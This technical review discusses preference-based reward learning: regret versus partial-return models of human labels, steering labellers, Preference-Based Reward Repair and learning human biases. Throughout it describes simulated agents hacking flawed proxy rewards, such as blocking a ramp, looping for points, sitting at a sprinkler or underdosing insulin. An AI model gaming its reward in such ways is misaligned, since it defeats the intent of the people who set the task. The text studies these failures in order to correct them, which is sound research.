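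- Each clip contains a single step. The labels then carry no information about the discount factor, although changing it can change the best policy.

The extra pairs in the delivery experiment addressed the first of these problems. The researchers set the reward after the end of a run to 0, so a clip that ended early gave the learner a fixed point for comparison. This assumes that people also assign no value to the time after a run ends, which might be wrong if, for example, a robot that finishes early can start another useful job.

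Identifiability assumes that labels follow the model exactly, so it does not show that regret is the better choice for labels from people. In simulations on 100 random grids, each model learned from its own labels. With 30 labels, regret led to near-optimal policies on 83 grids and partial return on 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91. When each model learned from the other's labels, partial return did better than regret. Regret may therefore be the more fragile assumption if people do not follow it. It is also slower to use, because every change to the learned reward changes the best policy, and the method must then re-estimate the values.

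### Reading regret as reward

If people judge by regret, most preference learning assumes the wrong model of human preferences, yet it often works. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

An algorithm that assumes partial return looks for numbers, one per step, whose sums over clips explain the labels. If the labels come from regret, the numbers that fit are the negated regrets of the individual steps, which researchers call the optimal advantage. For the van, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. The algorithm treats these numbers as rewards, although the true reward is −1 in both directions.

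The mistake is harmless if the best action in every situation scores exactly 0. The agent then gets its highest total score by choosing a best action every time, which also earns the most true reward. It may even learn faster, because it finds out immediately that a wrong turn loses 2 points instead of having to work this out from the length of the journey. In simulated grids, a standard learning algorithm improved faster on the learned advantages than on the true reward.

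A learned function contains errors, however, and the labels do not determine its overall level. Suppose the network's output is 1.5 points too high for every step. Its predictions about clips of equal length stay the same, but a step forward now scores 1.5 and a step back scores −0.5. A van can then gain 1 point per round trip by shuttling back and forth without ever arriving. In a task where the agent should keep going, an output that is too low can make it quit.

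Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs with labels generated by regret. They compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that chose the highest-scoring action in each situation, which is the correct way to use an advantage. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the agent could gain points by going round in a loop. Including steps with a reward of 0 after the end of a run brought the best scores closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

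Another limitation is that even exact advantages are specific to one environment. If the destination moved, a reward of −1 per step would still be correct, but a van following the old advantages would go to the old address.

The same argument suggests a different way to interpret chatbot training. Annotators usually compare single replies, and training then treats each reply as a task separate from the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards, but if they are advantages, they already include the effect of a reply on what follows, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and builds regret into the training objective. However, the human evidence for regret comes from a task with a van moving on a grid, and people may judge chatbot replies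 differently.

### Whose idea of the best behaviour?

The regret model assumes that people know what the best behaviour is. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when they don't. A person wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, next to the treasure, so the person prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. An algorithm that assumes the regret model and uses the grid's true dynamics, in which the grid does not wrap around, infers that the person attaches a large reward to the left edge.

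Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds the person's own estimate of future return, correct or not, to the partial return. It resembles the change in expected return, except that the algorithm has to learn the estimate from the labels. They prove that, under two assumptions about how people's preferences fit together, the reward can be separated from the person's mistaken belief.

People may also have the agent's limitations in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. In the paper's human study, changing what participants believed about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. This is a problem for the regret model, which always measures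 against perfect behaviour. It also suggests that labels which fit that model could be dangerous for an agent that never becomes perfect. *SP3O* (2026), a method that learns from clips without a separate reward model, uses a model of human preferences that lies between partial return and regret. That model assumes only that people understand how the policy they are watching would continue.

### Changing the people instead of the model

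Another way to reduce the mismatch between people and the model is to bring people's labels closer to the model that the algorithm assumes, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to do in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They again taught everyone the reward of the delivery game, then randomly assigned them to a control group, a group steered towards partial return or a group steered towards regret.

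In one experiment, participants saw the partial return or the regret of each clip on screen but were not told to use it. Showing these values would be impossible in practice, but the experiment shows how much people's preferences can be influenced. In another, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then labelled clips without seeing any numbers. In a follow-up, participants received the same training and then switched to a new game, with a spaceship and different rewards. The smallest intervention changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

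The table gives the percentage of labels that each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
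| Different question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Every intervention moved people towards partial return, by 10 to 27 percentage points. Only the on-screen numbers and the training in the same game moved them towards regret. One reason is that regret already predicted the labels better than partial return did in all four control groups, which left less room for an increase. This also supports the 2022 result with new participants. Fatigue may also have contributed. In the new game, people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation than people trained in partial return.

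A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return could disagree. In the control group, regret predicted 65.9% of the labels and change in expected return predicted 67.8%. With ten people per group, this difference is too small to show which measure people follow when luck matters. New questions did not significantly change how well the labels fitted the model each question was meant to favour. The question designed for change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly improved the fit with regret instead.

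Rewards learned from steered labels usually led to near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from the control group's labels. The exception was training people in partial return in the original game, where the labels fitted the model much better but the learned rewards were still poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the missing information described above, since they had chosen these clips largely at random and too few ended early. Adding 50 artificial labels for suitable pairs improved the results. In the new game, training people in regret improved the learned rewards without improving the fit of the labels, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance or to something other than the human model. The significance tests on the labels also call for some caution, because they count each label separately even though only nine or ten people supplied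 each set in the smaller experiments.

### Does training change what people want?

People who answer differently after training may have changed their preferences or only how they report them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how people turn their reward into a label, not the reward itself. They also consider whether the interventions simply taught people the reward more thoroughly. If so, they argue, one group's labels should have fitted both models best. Instead, in their main experiments, the labels that best fitted each model came from the group steered towards it.

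This answer is persuasive about the size of the shift towards partial return, but it does not rule out some general improvement. In the original game, the preferences of people trained in regret also fitted partial return better than the control group's did. The researchers accept that the effects may be mixed, but they expect the mixing to be small.

The experiments cannot settle the wider objection, because the researchers assigned the reward and participants had no views about brick roads for training to change. People who label medical advice or political arguments do have views, and telling them which answer is correct could influence or hide those views. Even in these experiments, some participants felt a conflict with the rule they were taught. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in partial return rated their rule 4.2 on average, compared with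 6.3 for those trained in regret. Many labels in the partial-return group therefore reflect a calculation that the labeller did not consider the right way to choose. An algorithm built for partial return can still use these labels, because it accounts for future rewards separately, but anyone who later reads them as opinions will be misled.

Leaving people untrained does not avoid the problem entirely. A question such as "Which path do you prefer?" lets each person choose a rule, but the algorithm assumes that they all chose the same one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers once they believed a system would learn from them. A developer who trains labellers could at least ask untrained people to compare full runs of the finished policy. Partial return and regret rank full runs from the same starting point in largely the same way, so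 the result would depend much less on which rule people use.

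## Repairing a flawed reward with full-trajectory labels

Because the main models of human choice largely agree on full runs, researchers who label full runs can study other faults without first settling how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues relied on this when they tested Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), first posted in October 2025. PBRR uses preferences to correct a hand-written reward function. Designers usually make such corrections by trial and error, training an agent, watching what it does and editing the reward. This is slow and takes expertise in reinforcement learning that many people who know the task don't have.

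### How the repair works

PBRR keeps the proxy reward and learns only what to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The correction g is a neural network that adds a positive or negative number to the reward at each step, and its output starts at zero. Some correction exists for every true reward, but the method helps most when that correction is simple. For example, mean speed is a reasonable reward for most driving, and perhaps only the reward for leaving a car on the ramp needs to change.

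The method also needs a reference policy, i.e., some existing way of doing the task, such as a policy that imitates a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. Collect a preference between every run of the trained policy and every run of the reference policy.
4. Fit g again, using all the labels collected so far.

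In the first round, g is zero, so the trained policy exploits the proxy's flaws, and each label compares the exploit with more ordinary behaviour.

The loss for fitting g has three terms:

loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed with the repaired reward. The other terms discourage corrections, and which one applies to a pair depends on whether the original proxy agrees with the label on the order of the two runs. Let g(A) be the total correction over run A.

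- L⁺ applies when the proxy and the label agree. It is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over those pairs, and it assumes that a proxy that ranks two runs correctly also gives their steps the right rewards.
- L⁻ applies when they disagree. It is the average of g² for the preferred run only, so g can lower the other run's return without a penalty. It assumes that the proxy overpaid the worse run, not that it underpaid the better one.

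Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy optimistic if the reward it gives a step is never lower than the true reward, and they argue that most known examples of reward hacking come from excessive optimism. In their experiments, λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of pairs on which the proxy and the label agree, so the two assumptions lose influence as labels accumulate.

### One misranked pair

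In the ramp example, suppose the proxy return of a run is its mean speed. The trained policy blocks the ramp, which gives a mean speed of 27 metres per second. The reference policy merges clumsily, which gives 24.5. A smooth merge, which neither policy has tried, would give 26 and the shortest commute of the three.

The label favours the clumsy merge over blocking because the clumsy merge has a shorter commute. Under the proxy, the Bradley-Terry formula gives this choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 8%, so the pair adds 2.58 to the loss. Suppose training moves the clumsy merge from 2.5 points below blocking to one point above it, which cuts the pair's loss to 0.31. L_pref is the same however g divides this 3.5-point shift between the two runs. The table shows three ways to divide it, assuming none affects the smooth merge.

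| Correction | Clumsy merge | Blocking | Smooth merge | L⁻ | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the clumsy merge by 3.5 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 12.25 | Clumsy merge |
| Raise one and lower the other by 1.75 | 26.25 | 25.25 | 26 | 3.06 | Clumsy merge |
| Lower blocking by 3.5 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 26 | 0 | Smooth merge |

Only the last correction avoids the penalty, and it leads the next policy to try the smooth merge. The other two corrections would teach the agent to copy the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in this kind of problem with n possible actions, PBRR needs one label to find the best action, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 labels on average.

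The repair can also stop too early. In the next round, the smooth merge beats the clumsy one under both the proxy and the label, so L⁺ discourages any further change. If a fourth manoeuvre has the shortest commute but a mean speed of only 25, the policy never performs it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example, and they describe a fuller version of PBRR that sometimes compares other policies, chosen because the labels leave the most doubt about them. Finding those policies is intractable in complex simulators, so their main experiments omit this step.

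### Four tasks with a hidden reward

| Task | True reward | Proxy reward | Result of maximising the proxy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules, 192 steps | Balances health, economic and political costs | Leaves out the political cost | Strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | Imitates strategies that governments used |
| Insulin dosing, 5,760 steps | A standard measure of the patient's health risk | Puts the cost of treatment first | Low costs and poor health | Imitates a few demonstrations by an automatic controller |
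| Traffic, 300 steps | Short mean commute | High mean speed | Automated cars block the ramp | Imitates a few demonstrations by a model of human drivers |
| Tomato garden, 100 steps | Pays for the first visit to each tomato | Also pays for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | The robot stays at the sprinkler | Waters three of the nine tomatoes |

The first three tasks come from Pan and colleagues, and the tomato garden comes from a set of small test problems that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used all four tasks to study reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopted that set-up but rearranged the garden to make it harder.

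Researchers have defined the true reward in the insulin task in two ways. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who struggles to pay, so their true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including about $1,350 for each emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin, and their proxy was health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and cost the proxy, and PBRR's tests do the same. Both choices are defensible, which shows how much the "true" reward in a simulated test depends on whose interests the experimenter has in mind.

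### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

A common defence against a flawed reward leaves the reward alone and penalises the policy for straying from a trusted base policy:

maximise J_proxy(policy) − λ × D(policy, base policy)

Here J_proxy is the expected return under the proxy, and D measures how much the two policies differ. Developers of language models usually compare the probabilities of the two policies' actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing how often the policies reach each situation is safer. In the insulin task, a policy can have almost the same action probabilities as the base policy but tend to give slightly less insulin, and these small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

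They also prove a bound on what such a penalty can achieve:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation r between the two rewards is also measured on the base policy's behaviour. χ² is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² = 4 with the same r and proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy.

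Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report results on a scale from the reference policy to an oracle, an agent trained directly on the true reward:

scaled score = (J(policy) − J(reference)) / (J(oracle) − J(reference))

The reference policy scores 0 and the oracle scores 1. The results below are from Laidlaw and colleagues, converted to this scale with their base policy as the reference.

| Task | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on situations reached |
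|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −40.8 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Pandemic rules | −1.8 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Insulin dosing | −18.0 | −0.03 | 0.86 |
| Tomato garden | −1.3 | 0.18 | 1.24 |

In the garden, two penalised policies beat the agent trained on the true reward, so the oracle's score isn't a strict upper bound. Their base policy had also learned from the true reward, then had a 10% chance of a random move at each step. Staying near it probably helped them find behaviour that direct training missed. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which nobody could do in practice.

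The pandemic result shows that a strong penalty keeps the policy close to a mediocre base policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. PBRR instead changes the reward, so the final policy can move far from the reference policy.

### PBRR against its rivals

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five baselines. One trained on the unchanged proxy with a divergence penalty. Another learned a reward from scratch, using the pairs on which several reward networks disagreed most, and had access to runs of the reference policy. A third was the residual reward model of Cao and colleagues. The remaining two added a divergence penalty to learning from scratch and to the residual model. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalties for these baselines, an advantage they did not give PBRR.

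A residual reward model also adds a learned correction to a proxy, but it uses neither L⁺ nor L⁻, and it is trained only on comparisons between runs of the current policy. Cao and colleagues first rescale the proxy to a size similar to the correction, which they limit to between −1 and 1 per step. The PBRR paper describes the same limit for its version of the baseline but mentions no rescaling. If the proxy's reward for a step were 5 points too high, a correction of at most 1 could not remove the error, so the PBRR paper's version may have been weaker than the original method.

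The main results are averages over three random seeds. After two rounds of labels, PBRR scored much higher than every baseline in the garden, insulin and pandemic tasks, but learning from scratch did equally well in the traffic task. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks, and it always outperformed the reference policy. The plots cut off scores below −1, so they don't show how badly the worst policies did.

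Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six seeds for PBRR and the four baselines that learn from preferences. For each method, they averaged the middle five of the nine results. PBRR significantly beat each baseline in at least one round on every task except traffic. That standard is lenient when there are many rounds, but no baseline significantly beat PBRR in any round after labelling began.

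PBRR used fewer labels than the methods it was compared with, but it still needed many. Two rounds took 722 labels each in the garden and traffic tasks, 3,042 in the insulin task and 12,482 in the pandemic task. These counts are high partly because PBRR compares every run of one policy with every run of the other. In each pandemic round, 79 runs of each policy produced 6,241 pairs. People could probably rank those 158 runs with far fewer comparisons, but the study did not test this.

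### Why the other methods failed in the garden

In the simple garden environment, the method that learned from scratch was trained on about 1,800 labels, including many for pairs in which the run that visited more tomatoes was better. It learned to reward every step onto a tomato square, although the true reward counts only the first visit, and its policy kept returning to a single tomato.

The residual reward model started with a policy that went straight to the sprinkler. All its comparisons were between such runs, and the better runs passed more of the three tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward for that part of the garden, and the next policy went there again. As a result, the method never learned about the tomatoes elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that residual models did well in robot tasks because the proxies there already led to useful progress.

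PBRR without L⁺ and L⁻ failed differently. It raised the reward for the reference policy's behaviour, as in the first two rows of the merging example, and the agent then returned to the same three tomatoes. Removing both terms made results worse and less stable on all four tasks. Removing only L⁺ did more harm than removing only L⁻ in the pandemic task, and the reverse was true in the insulin task. The traffic and garden tasks needed only one of the two terms. Adding L⁺ and L⁻ to the residual methods made them as efficient as PBRR only in traffic, so the choice of pairs also matters.

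### Proxies that are not optimistic

L⁻ assumes that the proxy pays too much for bad behaviour, so a proxy that pays too little for good behaviour is a harder test. The insulin proxy already does this, because it penalises healthy treatment for its cost, and PBRR still beat every baseline. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a further proxy for each of the other tasks:

- In the garden, they added a negative reward for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR eventually came close to the best possible result but needed more labels than before.
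- In traffic, they removed the reward for speed from the true reward. One round of labels was enough to repair it.
- In the pandemic task, they made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller than in the true reward. PBRR again needed fewer labels than learning from scratch.

The pandemic proxy is a weaker test than it seems. Shrinking a penalty can only raise the reward, so this proxy is still optimistic under the paper's definition, even though it makes strict lockdowns look worse relative to lax ones.

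PBRR also needs a proxy that contains some information about the task. When the researchers replaced the garden proxy with a random neural network, PBRR did not find a near-optimal policy. They recommend learning from scratch if nobody can write a reward that is at least partly right.

### Training longer on the repaired reward

PBRR fits its correction to the behaviour of the policies it trained, so a new policy might still exploit a flaw in the repaired reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by training new policies, with different random seeds, on the final repaired rewards for the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. All three rewards again led to near-optimal results. When they continued training for longer than PBRR had, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

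The insulin result matters because the main experiments used relatively little training. To save time, the researchers trained each insulin policy for about 1.5 million steps, compared with about 50 million in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues. They checked that this was enough to exploit the original proxy and to get close to the best result with the true reward, but it was not enough to expose the remaining error in the repaired reward.

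They suggest training the final policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but the number of steps is only a rough measure of how likely training is to exploit flaws in the reward. A larger network or a better algorithm might exploit the insulin error sooner, and without the hidden reward nobody would see the score fall. A developer could keep collecting labels on the final policy's behaviour, since each round of PBRR is designed to catch this kind of error.

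### The case for labelling whole runs

Most simulated tests use short clips, which make it easier to tell which behaviour earned a label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole runs because labels based on summed rewards, which are easy to compute, can then match labels based on regret. There is evidence that people's choices between clips fit regret better than summed rewards, so regret labels would be more realistic, but they are impractical to compute in these simulators.

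The change in expected return differs from the partial return only by V(end) − V(start). If two runs share a start state and an end state, these terms cancel in the comparison, and models based on either quantity predict the same choices. If the outcomes of actions are also certain, the regret model predicts those choices too.

Suppose the delivery van starts five steps from its destination and loses 1 point per step. One run goes straight there, and another takes nine steps.

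| | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | −9 | −4 | 4 |

The difference is 4 under every model, so each predicts that people choose the direct route 98% of the time. On two-step clips of the same van, the partial return model predicted 50%.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that whole-run labels are more faithful to human judgement. They also argue that such labels let a test measure whether a method can repair a proxy separately from whether it can learn under a wrong human model. Isolating the proxy error is useful, but it doesn't require whole runs. Labels on short clips would also exclude human-model error if the program that generated them and the method that learned from them both used summed rewards. Whole runs are needed to support the claim that the labels are realistic, meaning that people would label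 the same pairs in roughly the same way.

That claim is strongest in the garden, where each move has a predictable outcome. The paper states that the compared runs begin and end in the same state. This is reasonable if the end of an episode counts as a final state with no future value, but not if people care about the infections or traffic jams that remain when the simulation stops. Chance also affects how infections spread, so a good policy can have a bad run. Unlike regret, summed rewards would penalize the policy for that bad luck.

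Each insulin run represents 20 days, but the researchers cut it into three equal pieces to save computer memory, so the labels don't cover whole runs. Two middle pieces can begin and end at very different glucose levels, so the V terms no longer cancel, and the labels follow the partial return model that the researchers wanted to avoid. The researchers also discount rewards by 1% per step. If the discount restarts in each piece, 99% of the weight falls on roughly the first 38 hours of almost seven days, whereas few people comparing two pieces would ignore everything after the second day.

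### The price of one label per run

A single label on a 300-step traffic run records whether the run was better or worse than another, but not which steps made the difference. If the worse run contains both a blocked ramp and hard braking, the network can fit the label by lowering the reward for either. Determining which one matters requires other pairs in which the two occur separately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this credit assignment problem caused much of the noise in their results.

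The penalties in PBRR's loss don't solve the problem, because they apply to the total correction over a run. If g adds 5 points to one step of a preferred run and subtracts 5 from another step, the total and L⁻ are both zero, even though both corrections may be wrong. Comparisons with the reference policy help when the two policies differ in one obvious way, as at the sprinkler, but help less when two pandemic strategies differ on most of 192 days.

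A study with people would face a related difficulty, because someone comparing two long runs might remember only the last part or judge from a few striking moments. Using whole runs reduces disagreement about which quantity people compare, but it may lead them to make more errors when comparing it.

### Labels without a wrong human model

The labels in the main experiments come from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the hidden reward, and PBRR fits its correction with the same formula and discount. The labels can contain random errors, but PBRR's model of how they are generated is correct, so a poor result must come from the repair method, the data or the policy optimiser. As with other simulated teachers, the scores are weak evidence of how well PBRR would do with people.

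Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier labels in the garden by dividing every difference in return by a temperature T. Raising T makes the labels less consistent, as lowering β does in B-Pref, and T = 1 gives the usual model. A pair that gets the right label 90% of the time at T = 1 gets it only 75% of the time at T = 2. PBRR's results didn't change at T = 1.1 but got worse at T = 2.

Doubling the temperature has the same effect on labels as halving the true reward. A method that learns from scratch can learn a reward half as large, which leads to the same best policy. PBRR cannot do this so easily, because the proxy keeps its original size and L⁺ discourages corrections where the proxy was already right. Its poorer results at T = 2 may come partly from this mismatch in scale and not only from the extra labeling mistakes. The test does not cover systematic errors, since every label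 still depends only on the hidden return.

Systematic labeling errors could leave flaws in the proxy uncorrected, because PBRR protects the proxy from correction where it agrees with a label. If people watching only the highway also preferred the run with the blocked ramp, L⁺ would discourage correcting the flaw in mean speed. Some methods try to handle errors in the reward and the labels together. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards on which either value estimates or annotators disagree, but that study also used simulated annotators.

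### Which guarantee covers the experiments

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for the fuller version of PBRR, which adds extra exploration. If returns are a linear function of known features, the total policy regret over T rounds is at most a quantity that grows roughly with √T, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks as T increases. They checked this on three random problems with six states each. Total regret grew more slowly than √T, but they had to use a much smaller margin of uncertainty than the proof requires.

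The main experiments used the simpler version, which always compares the current policy with the reference policy. By Theorem 4.3, which covers this version, if the best policy for the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, that policy earns at least as much true return as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the labels include every pair of runs the two policies can produce and that the repaired reward reproduces every label. In the simplest case, the current policy is the best one under the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward. Because the repaired reward ranks every labelled pair correctly, those runs also have no more true regret than the reference runs.

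The theorem requires error-free labels based on regret and a correction fitted with the regret preference model. The experiments use labels based on summed rewards, with random errors, and fit the correction with a model that also assumes summed rewards. The bounds for the fuller version assume Bradley-Terry labels based on returns, but they don't cover the algorithm used in the main experiments, so neither the theorem nor the bounds apply exactly to the reported scores.

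Even where Theorem 4.3 holds, it guarantees only that the repaired policy will be no worse than the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that PBRR did about as well when they replaced the usual reference with a randomly initialised policy, but the theorem then guarantees only that the repaired policy will be no worse than the random one.

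## Learning a person's biases together with the reward

PBRR learns a correction to the proxy reward but takes its human model as given. A method could also learn the human model, and so allow for a person's mistakes when it infers what they want. Most research on this idea uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. The usual human model there is noisy rationality, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model:

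P(a person in situation s takes action a) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

As before, Q(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a, and β sets how consistent the choices are. This model allows for random slips but not for errors that are always in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Noisy rationality cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

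### One choice, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward paired with a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. If a driver takes the coast road instead of the motorway, at least three reward-planner pairs explain the choice.

| Planner | Reward for coast road | Reward for motorway | A car that maximises this reward |
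|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the road with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Takes the coast road |
| Anti-rational: takes the road with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the motorway |
| Indifferent: takes the coast road whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Takes either |

Watching the driver on every other road would not help. An observer can always explain the behaviour with a reward of 1 for whatever the driver does and 0 for everything else. Reversing both the reward and the planner fits equally well, as does a reward of zero with a planner that repeats the observed behaviour. Any reward fits the evidence if the planner ignores it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an assistant adopts, some reward that fits the evidence gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

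When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, which here means the one that the shortest computer program can express. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the driver's behaviour has 10,000 lines. No pair of planner and reward can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward also reproduces the behaviour. The three pairs in the table need only a few extra lines. A realistic account must also specify what the driver wants and how strong each bias is. It might take 12,000 lines, so a search for the shortest program would reject it.

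Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. They argue, for example, that an account of anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence what people will pay, must specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also show, without relying on the conjecture, that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of a program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's true reward from its exact opposite.

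An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and Alice is rational under both. An observer could tell which reward she has by seeing whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the observer knew what each step of her thinking referred to.

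### Two algorithms for learning the planner

Shah and colleagues tested two sets of extra assumptions. Both their algorithms assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and represent the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy.

The known-rewards algorithm also assumes that researchers know what the person wanted in some of the tasks:

1. Train the network on the tasks with known rewards until its policies match the person's.
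2. Fix the network. For every other task, adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the person's.

The joint algorithm needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal:

1. Simulate optimal agents with random rewards, and train the network to imitate them.
2. Fix the network, and infer a first estimate of the reward for each of the person's tasks.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until the policies match.

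Researchers can meet the known-rewards assumption in some tasks by teaching participants the reward, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery game described earlier. A method could learn how these participants judge, then be applied to tasks where nobody knows the reward. But people may have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. People may also improve with practice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning human suboptimality assume that the person's policy never changes.

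The tests used random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. A move could slip sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones:

- The naive discounter overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't expect to be tempted. It sets off for a large reward and stops at a smaller one on the way.
- The sophisticated discounter has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.
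- The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead and may never consider the largest reward.
- The overconfident demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties.
- The underconfident demonstrator overestimates that chance and makes long detours.

They also made a noisy version of each of the six, which chose actions randomly but was more likely to choose those it rated higher. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrated policies. The known-rewards algorithm used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to train the planner and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate either optimal or noisily rational agents, then used it to infer rewards without adapting it to the demonstrator. In another comparison, they replaced the network with an exact planning calculation.

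### Bias, noise and an approximate planner

The score is the true return of the best policy for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the highest possible return. The table averages the published scores over the six consistent demonstrators and the six noisy ones.

| Method | Consistent | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
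| Known-rewards algorithm | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Joint algorithm | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate network outweighed this gain. They base this on results with the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible return and the known-rewards algorithm recovered 86.9%. The joint algorithm recovered 86.2% according to the main text and 88.5% according to the full results.

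That comparison favours the exact planner, because its assumption that the demonstrator is optimal was almost correct. The conclusion also holds for the five consistent but biased demonstrators, since the exact planner beat both learning algorithms on all five. Shah and colleagues suggest that a wrong assumption can do so little harm in these grids because a method that assumes optimality can still identify the best square if the demonstrator eventually reaches it. An agent then only has to go there and stay.

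However, the exact planner did much worse than either learning algorithm when demonstrators were noisy. It scored 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, about the same as the network that assumed optimality. The experiment did not include an exact planner that accounted for noise, which would have been the strongest comparison for the learned planners. The results therefore show that the loss from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning when demonstrators were consistent, but not that it would in general.

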